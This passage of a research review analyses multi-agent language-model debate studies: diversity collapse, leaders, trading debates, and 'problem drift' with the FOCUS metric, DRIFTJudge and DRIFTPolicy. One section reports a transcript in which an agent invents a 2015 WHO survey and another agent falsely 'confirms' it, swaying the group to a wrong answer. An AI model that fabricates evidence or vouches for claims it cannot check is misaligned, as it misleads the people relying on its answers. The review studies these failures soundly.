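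With both remedies, variety was well above that of the first answers without debate, so they did more than prevent a loss. Much of the extra variety may come from giving agents different instructions at the start. The comparison did not include a group with the five ways of thinking but no discussion, which would have shown how much those instructions contributed.

Some of the variety also came from answers that ignored the task. One task was to explain how to carry an antique lamp that was too big for a backpack, using the backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. The winning answer discussed the relationship between object and container but never explained how to carry the lamp. In another case, the prompt was for a haiku and the response was an essay about haiku.

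Debate also lowered variety in groups of five models from different families, from 3.41 to 3.29 on the scientific ideas and from 2.89 to 2.63 on the household problems. These groups still ended up with more variety than any group of identical agents in ordinary debate.

### Leaders, group size and model strength

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of the group. They are a different team from the one that designed the collaborative protocol. Their agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic in AI research for several rounds and wrote one joint proposal. Each setting had 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. The Vendi score here measures variety among proposals from different groups. When five AI doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the majority agreed with the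 score 87% of the time.

| Group | Variety, all topics pooled | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from three fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

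The people in the table are roles in the agents' prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 scored quality out of 10. Chen and colleagues attribute the low variety of some groups to authority. A simpler explanation for the experts is that their prompts always specified an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic. That would explain why "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their titles, and why their neuroscience proposals kept combining synaptic plasticity with computer models and medical treatment.

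Comparing groups with and without a leader is more informative. Adding a leader reduced variety within a topic from 3.39 to 2.79 in new runs at temperature 0.3, and from 3.45 to 2.79 at 1.0. The evidence is less clear at the usual temperature of 0.7. Groups with a leader scored 2.29, but the paper gives 3.09 for leaderless groups in one place and implies 1.66 in another. The pooled scores in the table also rank groups with a leader above those without roles, but those scores include differences between topics as well as within them.

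The transcripts suggest how a leader narrows a discussion. In one on reinforcement learning, the leader told one collaborator to consider exploration and the other to consider problems of scale. Both did so without suggesting another direction, and the final title combined the two assignments. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and with an objection in fewer than 1%. Seniority alone didn't have this effect. In leaderless groups of equals, agents in senior roles produced slightly more variety than those in junior roles (3.02 against 2.89).

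Adding agents had little effect on variety. Within a topic, it rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Chen and colleagues divide these scores by the number of agents and treat the falling ratio as a loss of efficiency. But the score counts ideas across 50 separate discussions, so there is no reason for it to double when each group doubles in size. In Nguyen and colleagues' debates, variety among the scientific ideas fell from 2.54 with three agents to 2.42 with seven.

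The claim that stronger models produce less variety is even less certain. Chen and colleagues report variety scores of 1.66 for groups of experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 3.09 for the same groups running on DeepSeek-V3. But elsewhere the paper gives DeepSeek's expert groups a score of 2.20 and lists 3.09 as DeepSeek's score for groups without roles. With student roles, the two models scored about the same, 2.87 and 2.76. Nguyen and colleagues' results for single answers don't support the claim either, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more varied than the 8-billion-parameter version on three of four tasks.

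### Writing before talking

Advice to generate ideas separately comes from research on people. In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming with the claim that groups produce more ideas than individuals. Later experiments found that people working alone usually produced more ideas in total than the same number of people working in a group. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the difference to production blocking, in which only one person can speak at a time and the others forget or drop ideas while they wait. The nominal group technique avoids this by having everyone write down ideas before any discussion.

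Production blocking can't work the same way in language models, since an agent doesn't lose an idea while waiting for its turn. Having agents write separately first could still help, because it delays their influence on each other. An agent's first answer depends only on its prompt and on chance, but once its peers' answers are in its input, every agent is responding to much the same text.

When Chen and colleagues tried the technique, the agents' early contributions were more varied than in the standard discussion. With GPT-5.1, the final proposals scored 2.53 for variety when agents wrote first, compared with 1.66 in the standard discussion and 2.82 when agents saw the whole conversation from the start. With DeepSeek-V3 in senior roles, writing first scored 2.67 and full visibility 3.13, and full visibility scored higher on all 20 topics. With student roles, there was almost no difference.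 These results contradict the paper's conclusion that designs that preserve independence consistently increase variety.

Ideas can also lack variety when agents work independently. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas from GPT-4o became much less varied when each came from a separate session. A model that writes a list can see its earlier ideas and avoid them, while separate copies may all begin with the same idea. Writing separately is therefore of little use without different prompts or models. Exchanging written ideas can work well. In *The Wisdom of Agent Crowds* (2025), agents that did so scored 178.4% higher on the study's measures than models giving opinions independently, but they also received background prompts, which may explain part of the gain.

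### Four agents and a pile of cash

Investment decisions can be judged by their outcomes, but nobody knows the best portfolio in advance, and a group benefits if its members notice different things. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents specialising in areas such as macroeconomics, company value and risk divided money between cash and shares. The researchers then used historical prices to calculate how the portfolios would have performed over the next three months.

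In one debate, four agents first proposed to keep between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. After five rounds of criticising one another's portfolios and revising their own, all four held between 55% and 61% in cash.

Huang and colleagues track such changes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical portfolios and, measured in bits, 1 for two portfolios with nothing in common:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=H\Big(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

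$H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly a portfolio is spread. If all shares count as one holding, the divergence between the agents with the least and most cash fell from 0.147 at the start to 0.003 at the end.

The group moved to a position more cautious than any member's first proposal. Averaging can't explain this, because an average of those proposals must lie between 10% and 50%. One likely reason is that a critic can find fault with any share, while the case for cash is hard to attack. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that low-risk arguments are easy to agree with but don't necessarily lead to the best return for the risk.

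Prompts did little to stop the agents from converging. Huang and colleagues adjusted how combative the agents' criticism should be as the debate went on, but most of the disagreement had disappeared by the first revision, before the adjustment could take effect. Even prompts that aggressively discouraged convergence left the agents with similar, cash-heavy portfolios.

A firmer rule worked better in debates between two agents. If their portfolios became too similar after a revision, they had to revise again under an instruction that no portfolio could change by more than 10%. Over 35 historical scenarios, the average return rose from 1.79% to 2.62%, still below the 4.47% that would have come from dividing the money equally among the shares. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 0.50 to 0.64. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but Huang and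 colleagues tested several interventions and measures, so one such result is weak evidence. Gentler instructions had no measurable effect, and the benefit disappeared when a third agent joined.

### Is less variety the price of better ideas?

A user who wants one good idea loses nothing if other runs would have produced something similar. For that user, debate might be worth the loss of variety, and Nguyen and colleagues' quality scores support this. Debate beat the best of five first answers on every task with both main models, by 2.5 to 9.4 points.

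The size of the improvement depends on the judge. On a sample of 50 keywords, the Qwen judge scored debated scientific ideas 7.2 points higher than single answers, while GPT-5.4 scored them 2.0 points higher and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 1.4 points higher. All three judges preferred debate on all four tasks, and the Qwen judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81% of comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than the main scores suggest.

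But most of the loss in variety seems avoidable. The two remedies raised variety on every task and clearly lowered Qwen3-8B's quality on only one, the scientific ideas, by 2.5 points. In a small test, human annotators found the results of the modified debate more varied for 35 of 40 prompts. On quality, they preferred ordinary debate for 10 prompts and the modified version for 9, and rated the other 21 as ties. Variety fell and quality rose over the rounds because agents read one another's answers, but they apparently don't need to read everyone's to improve their own.

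Judging one idea at a time can hide the loss of variety, as Chen and colleagues' scores show. The experts' proposals received the highest marks for novelty but were the least varied as a set, while the students' proposals received the lowest marks and were the most varied. A proposal can be unusual compared with published research and still closely resemble what 49 other groups have written. The same limitation applies to a result in the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), in which VirSci, a system of agents that discuss ideas, scored 5.24 for novelty and a single-agent system scored 4.94.

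### Similar ideas or no new ones

Most of these results show that the agents' outputs became alike, not that the agents stopped developing ideas. The quality of answers from Nguyen and colleagues' agents kept rising through the fifth round, which would be unlikely if they had run out of ideas after the first. The trading agents reached a position that none of them had started with. In Chen and colleagues' discussions, the agents' contributions grew further apart in meaning over the rounds, even as the group settled on a general direction.

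A leader also seems to narrow the range of collaborators' ideas rather than stop them from contributing. Chen and colleagues measured how far each contribution was from the average of everything said before it. The distance was 0.295 for collaborators under a leader and 0.306 for agents in student groups, a difference that could be due to chance. The collaborators kept adding material, but it stayed closer to the leader's opening remarks than the students' material did to the opening remarks of their first speaker.

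In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of models held much longer conversations, lasting hundreds of rounds, without a fixed goal. Their vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings shrank slightly, so counting new words would not have revealed the narrowing. Human discussions of the same length covered a wider range of meanings.

Some conversations between models almost stop producing anything new. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other starting from an opening sentence, with no instruction to agree, and many of the exchanges became repetitive and stayed that way. However, the models had no task, and a 50-token limit often cut their replies off mid-sentence.

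## Problem drift: definition, measurement and frequency

Becker and colleagues define problem drift as a "systematic decay" in performance as agents "gradually diverge from the initial task". This definition combines a fall in quality with an explanation for it, but their main measure, FOCUS, covers only the fall in quality. On all ten tasks they tested, more debates got worse over the rounds than got better.

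### How FOCUS works

To calculate FOCUS, an experimenter needs an answer from the group after every round, not only at the end. Let $s_r$ be the score of the answer in round $r$. A multiple-choice answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a summary or a translation can score anything in between. FOCUS is the change since the previous round:

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = s_r - s_{r-1}$$

A debate has drifted if its FOCUS values add up to less than zero. In a debate of $R$ rounds, every score between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so these scores cancel:

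$$\sum_{r=2}^{R}\text{FOCUS}_r=(s_2-s_1)+(s_3-s_2)+\dots+(s_R-s_{R-1})=s_R-s_1$$

The total is the last score minus the first. It is the same whether quality falls a little in each round or sharply in one, so the formula doesn't measure whether the decline is "systematic" or happens "gradually", as the definition says.

Suppose a group answers a multiple-choice question over five rounds and scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The FOCUS values are 0, −1, 0 and 1, and their running total is 0, −1, −1 and 0. The debate drifts in the third round and recovers in the fifth, because Becker and colleagues count a recovery when the total returns to zero or rises above it. If the experimenter had stopped the debate after four rounds, it would count as never having recovered.

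Suppose a summary scores 0.72, 0.71, 0.71, 0.70, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.68 over seven rounds. The changes total −0.04, and the score never recovers. A reader might see no difference in quality between the first summary and the last, but this debate adds as much to the count of drifting debates as one that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Seven rounds on ten tasks

For each question, Becker and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B invent three suitable experts. For a German sentence, these were a professional translator, a native English speaker and a native German speaker. Three agents took these roles and debated for seven rounds. On its turn, each agent said whether it agreed with the current solution and, if not, proposed another. The agents then voted on the proposals. Ties, which occurred in 0.65% of votes, were broken at random. In a second version, the agents sought consensus on a shared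 draft instead of voting.

The agents could see only the previous round's messages and the solution that had won that round's vote. Every prompt repeated the task, but a good argument could drop out of the debate if no agent restated it. The debates ran on Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen2-7B at temperature 1.0. Becker and colleagues drew three random samples of 226 to 541 questions from each of the ten datasets.

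These are results for Llama with voting:

| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered, out of those that drifted | Ended better than round 1 | Ended worse than round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a sentence (ETPC) | 88.6% | 19.8% | 26.5% | 69.5% |
| Translation (WMT19) | 76.3% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 74.6% | 19.0% | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 20.8% | 44.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
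| Filling in a blank (WinoGrande) | 14.9% | 39.4% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1% | 25.9% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA-RAT) | 8.4% | 39.1% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Questions that need several steps (StrategyQA) | 6.6% | 18.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% |

Debates recovered most often on moral questions from the ETHICS dataset, at 45.4%. On these questions, 5.7% of debates ended better and 8.2% ended worse. On GPQA's science questions, the recovery rate was 23.3%, and 8.1% of debates ended better and 8.7% ended worse.

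Becker and colleagues attribute the high drift rates for paraphrases, translations and summaries to the number of acceptable answers. Agents can always find another way to word a text, and many small changes add up. Multiple-choice debates drift less often because the options are fixed, but when they do drift, the group's answer goes from entirely right to entirely wrong.

They also suggest that debates recover less often on complex tasks, but the figures only partly support this. They class both StrategyQA and AQUA-RAT as complex, yet the recovery rate on AQUA-RAT was twice the rate on StrategyQA and almost equal to that on WinoGrande, which they don't class as complex. The StrategyQA rate is also based on only about 22 drifting debates per sample.

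The first column seems to include debates that improved and then lost part of the gain. About 60% of the summary debates drifted without recovering, but only 54.1% ended below their first-round score. If drift meant falling below that score, at least 60% would have ended below it.

### Random changes also count as drift

An answer that changes at random will sometimes change for the worse. Suppose that a group answers correctly with probability 0.95 in every round, regardless of its previous answer. Over seven rounds, it has a 26% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one at least once. This rate of drift is higher than on any of the right-or-wrong tasks in the table, although the group's average performance never declines. In a real debate the agents see the current solution, so their answers change less often than in this example.

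Scores for written text are even more sensitive to chance. If seven versions of a translation receive seven different scores in random order, the first score is the lowest only one time in seven, so a later score falls below it 86% of the time. The drift rates of 75% to 89% on the generative tasks therefore aren't evidence of a decline by themselves.

A better test is to compare how many debates end worse than they began with how many end better, because random changes should produce about equal numbers of each. In the example with probability 0.95, each would make up 4.75% of debates.

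By this test, the decline on the generative tasks is real. In translation, 714 debates ended with a lower score and 135 with a higher one. The evidence is also clear for MMLU-Pro (97 worse, 45 better) and IFEval (175 and 90). On GPQA (59 and 55), AQUA-RAT (36 and 29) and WinoGrande (76 and 60), chance could explain the difference. ETHICS (86 and 60) and StrategyQA (57 and 37) are borderline. Losses may slightly outnumber gains even if the individual agents get no worse. In the martingale model of Choi and colleagues, agents are more often wrong together after they talk, which lowers the accuracy of their vote.

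The balance also depends on how many groups start out right, just as it did for the individual agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about single models that revise their answers. From the counts that Becker and colleagues report, one can calculate how often groups spoiled right answers and repaired wrong ones:

| Task | Right in round 1, wrong in round 7 | Wrong in round 1, right in round 7 |
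|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 20.8% | 14.0% |
| IFEval | 16.3% | 21.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| WinoGrande | 11.9% | 24.2% |
| ETHICS | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| StrategyQA | 7.4% | 17.0% |
| AQUA-RAT | 6.3% | 15.3% |

On five of the seven tasks, a group was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Accuracy on these tasks still fell because so many groups had started with the right answer. Right answers were less stable than wrong ones only on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the two hardest question sets for these agents.

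Becker and colleagues tested the other model and the consensus rule on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy fell between the first round and the seventh in all four combinations:

| Model | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.3% → 55.7% | 59.7% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.9% → 39.2% | 43.6% → 41.2% |

The decline therefore also occurs without a vote, though it was smaller. The results of a further run with a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, are hard to believe. Of 355 debates on MMLU-Pro, 209 ended worse, 106 ended better, 40 stayed wrong and none stayed right. If these counts are right, every group that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one, while most groups that began wrong ended right. An error in extracting or scoring the answers seems more likely than debate having this effect.

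### Lower scores and wandering conversations

A lower score does not always mean a worse answer. In one debate, the agents translated a German sentence as "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending." To make it sound more formal, they changed it to "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending." The reference translation was "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." The score fell from 56.6 out of 100 to 0, even though the new version had added "presumptuous", which is in the reference.

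That score is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. The first version shares a run of seven words with the reference, while the second shares no run longer than two, and BLEU is zero when no four-word sequence matches. For the frequencies in the table, Becker and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words and penalises synonyms less. But BERTScore also relies on a reference, so it can penalise a change that a reader would find harmless. A plain first translation is likely to be close to the reference already, and rewording it for style will more often move it away than closer. Some of the decline on generative tasks may therefore come from changes in style. This doesn't apply to the multiple-choice tasks, where a lower score means that the answer is wrong.

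FOCUS can also fall when the conversation stays on the subject. In another debate, the agents had to complete a sentence saying that Jan dusts her dresser more often than her fan because one of them is easier to reach. They first chose the dresser, which is right. One agent then argued, correctly, that Jan dusts the fan less because it is harder to reach, but gave "fan" as its answer. The others adopted that answer in the next round.

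Becker and colleagues tried to measure directly how far agents stray from the task. Like Ji, they converted texts into numbers that represent meaning, and they calculated how much the similarity between the task description and the messages changed from one round to the next. On MMLU-Pro, both this measure and FOCUS fell most at the beginning of the debate, but the correlation between them was only 0.024, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A weak correlation is unsurprising because the answer stays the same in most rounds, and FOCUS is then zero however far the conversation moves. Even so, the result does not support the idea that answers get worse because agents move away from the task.

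They rejected the semantic measure because agents may usefully discuss different parts of a question and still arrive at the right answer, and because the measure favours certain errors, such as ignoring the instructions. These are good reasons to use scores when the aim is to measure harm. But using scores means that they count any decline in the answers as "problem drift", even if the agents have stayed on the problem.

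### Carrying on after agreement

In 99% of the debates, the agents first agreed within two rounds, so a rule that ends a debate at the first agreement would have stopped almost all of them by then. Becker and colleagues let the debates run for seven rounds to study the effects of long interaction. In every round they prompted the agents to "Improve the current solution", even if the whole group had already accepted it, though the agents could reply that they agreed with it.

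On MMLU-Pro, the average score fell by 2.32 points between the first and second rounds and by another 2.87 points over the next five. More than half of the decline therefore came after almost every group had agreed at least once. A prompt that asked agents to change an answer only if they had found an error in it might have produced less drift, but Becker and colleagues did not test one.

Stopping after the first round would be the simplest remedy, but Becker and colleagues object that this would lose the improvement in the 4% to 38% of debates that end better than they began. They add that some systems can't stop so early because their agents have to work together over many steps.

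The first objection is weak unless someone can tell in advance which debates will improve. Letting every debate continue produces both gains and losses, and on all ten tasks the losses were more numerous. On MMLU-Pro, continuing gained 45 right answers and lost 97. Stopping after the first round would still leave some discussion, since the agents speak in turn and the second and third have read what came before. The second objection is stronger, but it concerns tasks unlike the ten in the experiment, each of which a group can answer in one round.

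### Whether drift needs a group

Becker and colleagues compare the later rounds of a debate with its first round. They have no self-reflection baseline, so they can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of repeated revision.

Single models show a similar pattern across tasks. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models to review and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. One set of questions was about ambiguous pronouns and the other about common misconceptions, and each question was posed with and without answer options. Without options, the models corrected many errors in the first round or two, then increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With options, they rarely changed their answers. Generative and multiple-choice debates differ in much the same way, so that difference can't be evidence that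 debating in a group causes the decline. The single models' losses were small, though, and in most cases accuracy stayed roughly level after the first revision.

Reading another model's answer may not make later rounds any more useful. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information about the right answer a model gained in each of up to five revisions. Almost all of the gain came in the first revision, whether the model was revising its own work or responding to a different model. Later revisions added little and could still make the answer worse.

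A better-known failure of single models occurs in long conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will calculate three hours, and must then revise its answer to five.

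Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over a conversation than when the models received it all at once. Rewording the instructions explains little of this drop, since models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The scoring favoured the conversations, because it gave a model credit for the best of its attempts.

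Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7 points when the models received all the information at once. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, and this may also be true of debates.

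But debating agents have the full task from the start, whereas the models in these conversations began with incomplete information. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which reports a training method that closed 75% to 100% of the gap on mathematics problems, distinguishes the two situations for this reason. A wrong answer in the second message of a conversation may be a reasonable guess from what the user has revealed so far, but missing information can't explain a wrong answer in the second round of a debate.

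Another experiment by Laban and colleagues is closer to a debate. At the end of a conversation, the user repeated all the information in one message and asked the model to try again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 90.9 when the same pieces were its only input. The model now had the whole task, as a debating agent does, but it also had its own earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on such attempts, even incorrect ones.

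Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of these earlier replies by removing them. They first repeated the comparison with five models, some of them much newer, and all five still did worse in conversation. Their scores fell by 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

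Some of those reversals may be due to chance, because repeated runs sometimes differed even at temperature 0. Still, the small average gain suggests that a model's own earlier text explains only a modest part of the loss. The effect also varied greatly between tasks. Removing the replies helped when the model had to choose the right software commands but hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because a partly finished program is worth keeping.

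Length alone doesn't make a conversation go wrong. Laban and colleagues also had the user reveal a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, asking each time for a translation of everything so far. The final translations were about as good as when the models saw the whole document at once. GPT-4o-mini scored 42.1 with the gradual version and 41.7 with the whole document, and GPT-4o scored 40.9 and 35.9. The models could keep the sentences they had already translated and add the new ones. Becker and colleagues' agents had only one sentence to translate, so they could contribute only by rewriting it, and 69.9% of those debates ended with a lower score.

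A model working alone can also spoil a finished translation by rewriting it. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, prolonged self-reflection scored even lower than prolonged debate, so the available comparison does not show that discussion harms translation more than solitary revision does. The evidence against discussion is stronger for questions with one right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents did worse after debating than after revising alone in all six of their main comparisons, although Li, Liu and Yuen found small differences that mostly favoured debate. Neither experiment used the personas or the seven rounds of Becker and colleagues' study, so it remains unknown how much of that study's decline on MMLU-Pro is a group-level effect.

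## Problem drift: causes, detection and repair

A fall in FOCUS shows that a group's answer got worse, but not what went wrong. To find out, Becker and colleagues asked eight experts in language processing (three doctoral students and five research assistants) to read excerpts from 170 debates that had drifted. Becker's team later used the list of errors from this study to instruct an adviser that steps in when a debate drifts.

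### What the experts saw

Language models did most of the work of compiling the list. Llama-3.1-70B looked at 200 debates, 20 from each task, that had ended with a lower score than they began with, and suggested a reason for each decline. ChatGPT condensed these reasons into 26 labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight types of error. The experts could give an excerpt more than one label:

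| Type of error | Examples | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | Repetition, circular discussion | 60 |
| Low-quality feedback | Too much criticism, too much agreement | 45 |
| Lack of clarity | Overanalysis, insignificant changes | 43 |
| Task non-compliance | Leaving the topic, ignoring instructions | 35 |
| Knowledge gap | Assumptions, invented facts | 28 |
| Logical error | Faulty reasoning, lack of common sense | 28 |
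| Low-quality engagement | Ignoring what others have said | 25 |
| Linguistic error | Bad grammar, text stuck in a loop | 23 |

The experts marked 8 excerpts as "other" and 29 as "none of these". The second label covered both debates with an unlisted error and debates that had not drifted, so up to 17% of the excerpts may have been false positives.

Task non-compliance is the type closest to the definition of problem drift, but the experts saw it in only 21% of the excerpts, and in some of those the agents had stayed on topic but ignored an instruction. So in most of these debates, the answer got worse while the agents were still working on the problem.

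The study can't show which errors cause drift. Each excerpt contained six messages, three from the drifting round and three from the round before, so the experts couldn't trace an error any further back. Their instructions also said that the last three messages were the drifting ones, so they knew where to look for a fault. Only one expert read each excerpt, so it is unknown whether a second would have chosen the same labels.

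The biggest gap is that there is no comparison with debates that kept a good answer. Agents that agree tend to repeat one another, whether or not they are right. If experts also found a lack of progress in 35% of rounds in debates that didn't drift, then this error, the most common in the table, would not help explain why debates drift.

### An invented survey

One published transcript shows how a false statement from one agent can spread to the others. The agents had to choose, from ten options, the percentage of children aged 13 to 15 in China who had been in a physical fight at school in the past year, as of 2015. They chose 19%, which was correct. They had no specific data and reached this answer partly by ruling out implausible options.

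In the second round, an agent in the role of a global health researcher cited a 2015 World Health Organization (WHO) survey of Chinese schools that had supposedly found 29%. No such report exists for that year. Another agent, in the role of a WHO data analyst, had supported 19% but switched to 29% and wrote that it could "confirm" that the report was reliable. The prompt that assigned this role gave it no access to WHO data.

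The group still voted for 19% in that round. In the next round, the third agent, a statistician, accepted the new figure and cited the analyst's assurance. The analyst then treated the agreement of all three agents, itself included, as further reason for confidence, and the group voted for 29%. The agents gave up the original answer easily because they had only a rough argument for it, and the invented survey looked like better evidence.

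### From repetition to a worse answer

In other debates, the agents had nothing to add but changed the answer anyway. The label "lack of progress" describes something close to degeneration-of-thought in groups, where agents repeat one another's arguments without adding new ideas. Repetition alone can't lower a score, but Becker and colleagues found that it often occurred with poor feedback and a lack of clarity. They suggest that once a solution is settled and the conversation has become redundant, the agents tend to propose small changes, some of which make the answer worse.

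For example, three agents had to say how Mrs Fairfax, the housekeeper in *Jane Eyre*, differs from the narrator. All three chose the right option, that she is more willing to take people at face value. In the next round, one agent proposed "more reserved in her observations" instead. It still called the first answer accurate but thought the alternative was more nuanced. A second agent agreed, and the group switched to the wrong option.

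On a biology question with four options, the agents agreed on option B for two rounds and repeated the same three reasons for it. One agent then suggested a refinement it labelled "Option B-variant", and the group adopted this answer although it was not among the options.

This account would explain how a group with nothing useful left to add can still make a finished answer worse. The instruction to improve the solution in every round probably contributed. Repetition is usually harmless, though, since nearly all groups agreed early and most debates on MMLU-Pro never drifted. One could test the explanation by comparing how often answers get worse after a repetitive round and after a round with a new argument, but Becker and colleagues did not do this.

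The account also fits the definition of degeneration-of-thought only until the debate drifts. The agent that proposed the new reading of Mrs Fairfax produced a new thought, and the group mistakenly preferred it to a better one.

### Detecting drift without the answers

FOCUS requires the correct answer, which a working system doesn't have. Becker and colleagues therefore built DRIFTJudge, a language model that compares the group's solutions from two consecutive rounds. If it rates the earlier one higher, the system treats the debate as drifting.

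On MMLU-Pro, DRIFTJudge had a recall of 0.50, meaning that it caught half of the real drifts. Its specificity was 0.92, so it raised a false alarm in 8% of the comparisons without drift. Its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was only 0.11. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the answer really got worse, these figures are related by

$$0.11=\frac{0.50\,p}{0.50\,p+0.08\,(1-p)},$$

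which gives a $p$ of about 0.019. Out of 1,000 comparisons, one would therefore expect roughly these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The answer got worse | 10 | 9 |
| The answer did not get worse | 78 | 903 |

Eight out of nine alarms from DRIFTJudge are false, because drift is so rare that even a small error rate on rounds without drift produces more alarms than the real cases do. DRIFTJudge was right in 91% of comparisons between consecutive rounds, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right in about 98%. A seven-round debate has six such comparisons, so DRIFTJudge would raise nearly one false alarm for every two debates.

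Becker and colleagues wanted high specificity to avoid disturbing debates that were going well, and they acknowledge that detection needs to improve. A simple improvement for multiple-choice tests would be to have a program rule out rounds in which the group keeps the same option, since the score can't fall in those rounds, and send only the rest to a judge.

*The Value of Variance* (2026) proposes detecting debates that collapse by measuring uncertainty within each agent's reasoning, between pairs of agents, and in the whole system's decision. These measures can be computed without an answer key, but disagreement between agents can't reveal an error they all share. For example, checking for disagreement would have missed the shared error in most groups of reasoning agents on Shao's reworded card puzzle.

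### Two ways to repair a debate

Becker and colleagues tried two responses to a drift alarm. In regeneration, they discard the drifting round and run it once more, hoping that chance will produce a better discussion. In DRIFTPolicy, they keep the round and add a fourth agent to advise the others. Its prompt begins "The current discussion is going badly", lists the eight types of error and requests concise feedback on how to improve the discussion.

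DRIFTPolicy's main result is that it repaired 31% of drifting debates, not counting those that recovered without help. Without a remedy, an average of about 49 of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro drifted at some point and about 13 of those recovered, leaving 36. DRIFTPolicy reduced that number to 25, a fall of 30.6%. Regeneration reduced it to about 28, and the difference of three debates between the two remedies could be due to chance.

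Becker and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how the system detected drift in this experiment. They describe the experiment as a test of repair when drift is known to have occurred, which suggests that they used the correct answers to identify it, but they credit the result to DRIFTPolicy combined with DRIFTJudge. If DRIFTJudge did the detection and missed half of the real drifts, DRIFTPolicy must have repaired well over half of the drifting debates that DRIFTJudge caught.

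The effect on accuracy was less encouraging. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro after one round and after seven, with DRIFTJudge deciding when to step in:

| Model and decision rule | No remedy | DRIFTPolicy | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 60.3% → 55.7% | 63.3% → 60.1% | 59.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consensus | 59.7% → 57.5% | 60.8% → 56.7% | 61.2% → 57.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, voting | 42.9% → 39.2% | 40.2% → 39.4% | 42.3% → 38.1% |
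| Qwen2-7B, consensus | 43.6% → 41.2% | 41.9% → 39.5% | 39.7% → 35.7% |

With Llama and voting, DRIFTPolicy raised the final score by 4.5 points. But those debates were already 3 points ahead after the first round, before the adviser could have intervened, because the judge needs two rounds to compare. The loss between the first and last rounds shrank from 4.7 points to 3.1, so about 1.5 points of the gain can be attributed to the adviser. Regeneration did slightly better on this measure, reducing the loss to 2.6 points.

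Qwen2-7B with voting shows the problem more clearly. With the adviser, the loss fell from 3.7 points to 0.8, but the final score was almost the same as without it. The loss was smaller mainly because the debates started from a lower score.

In four of the eight comparisons, accuracy fell further with a remedy than without one. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so they don't prove that the remedies did harm. False alarms could still do harm, because an adviser that wrongly tells a group its discussion is going badly may lead it to abandon a right answer. Giving the same advice in randomly chosen rounds would show how much of the effect depends on detecting drift.

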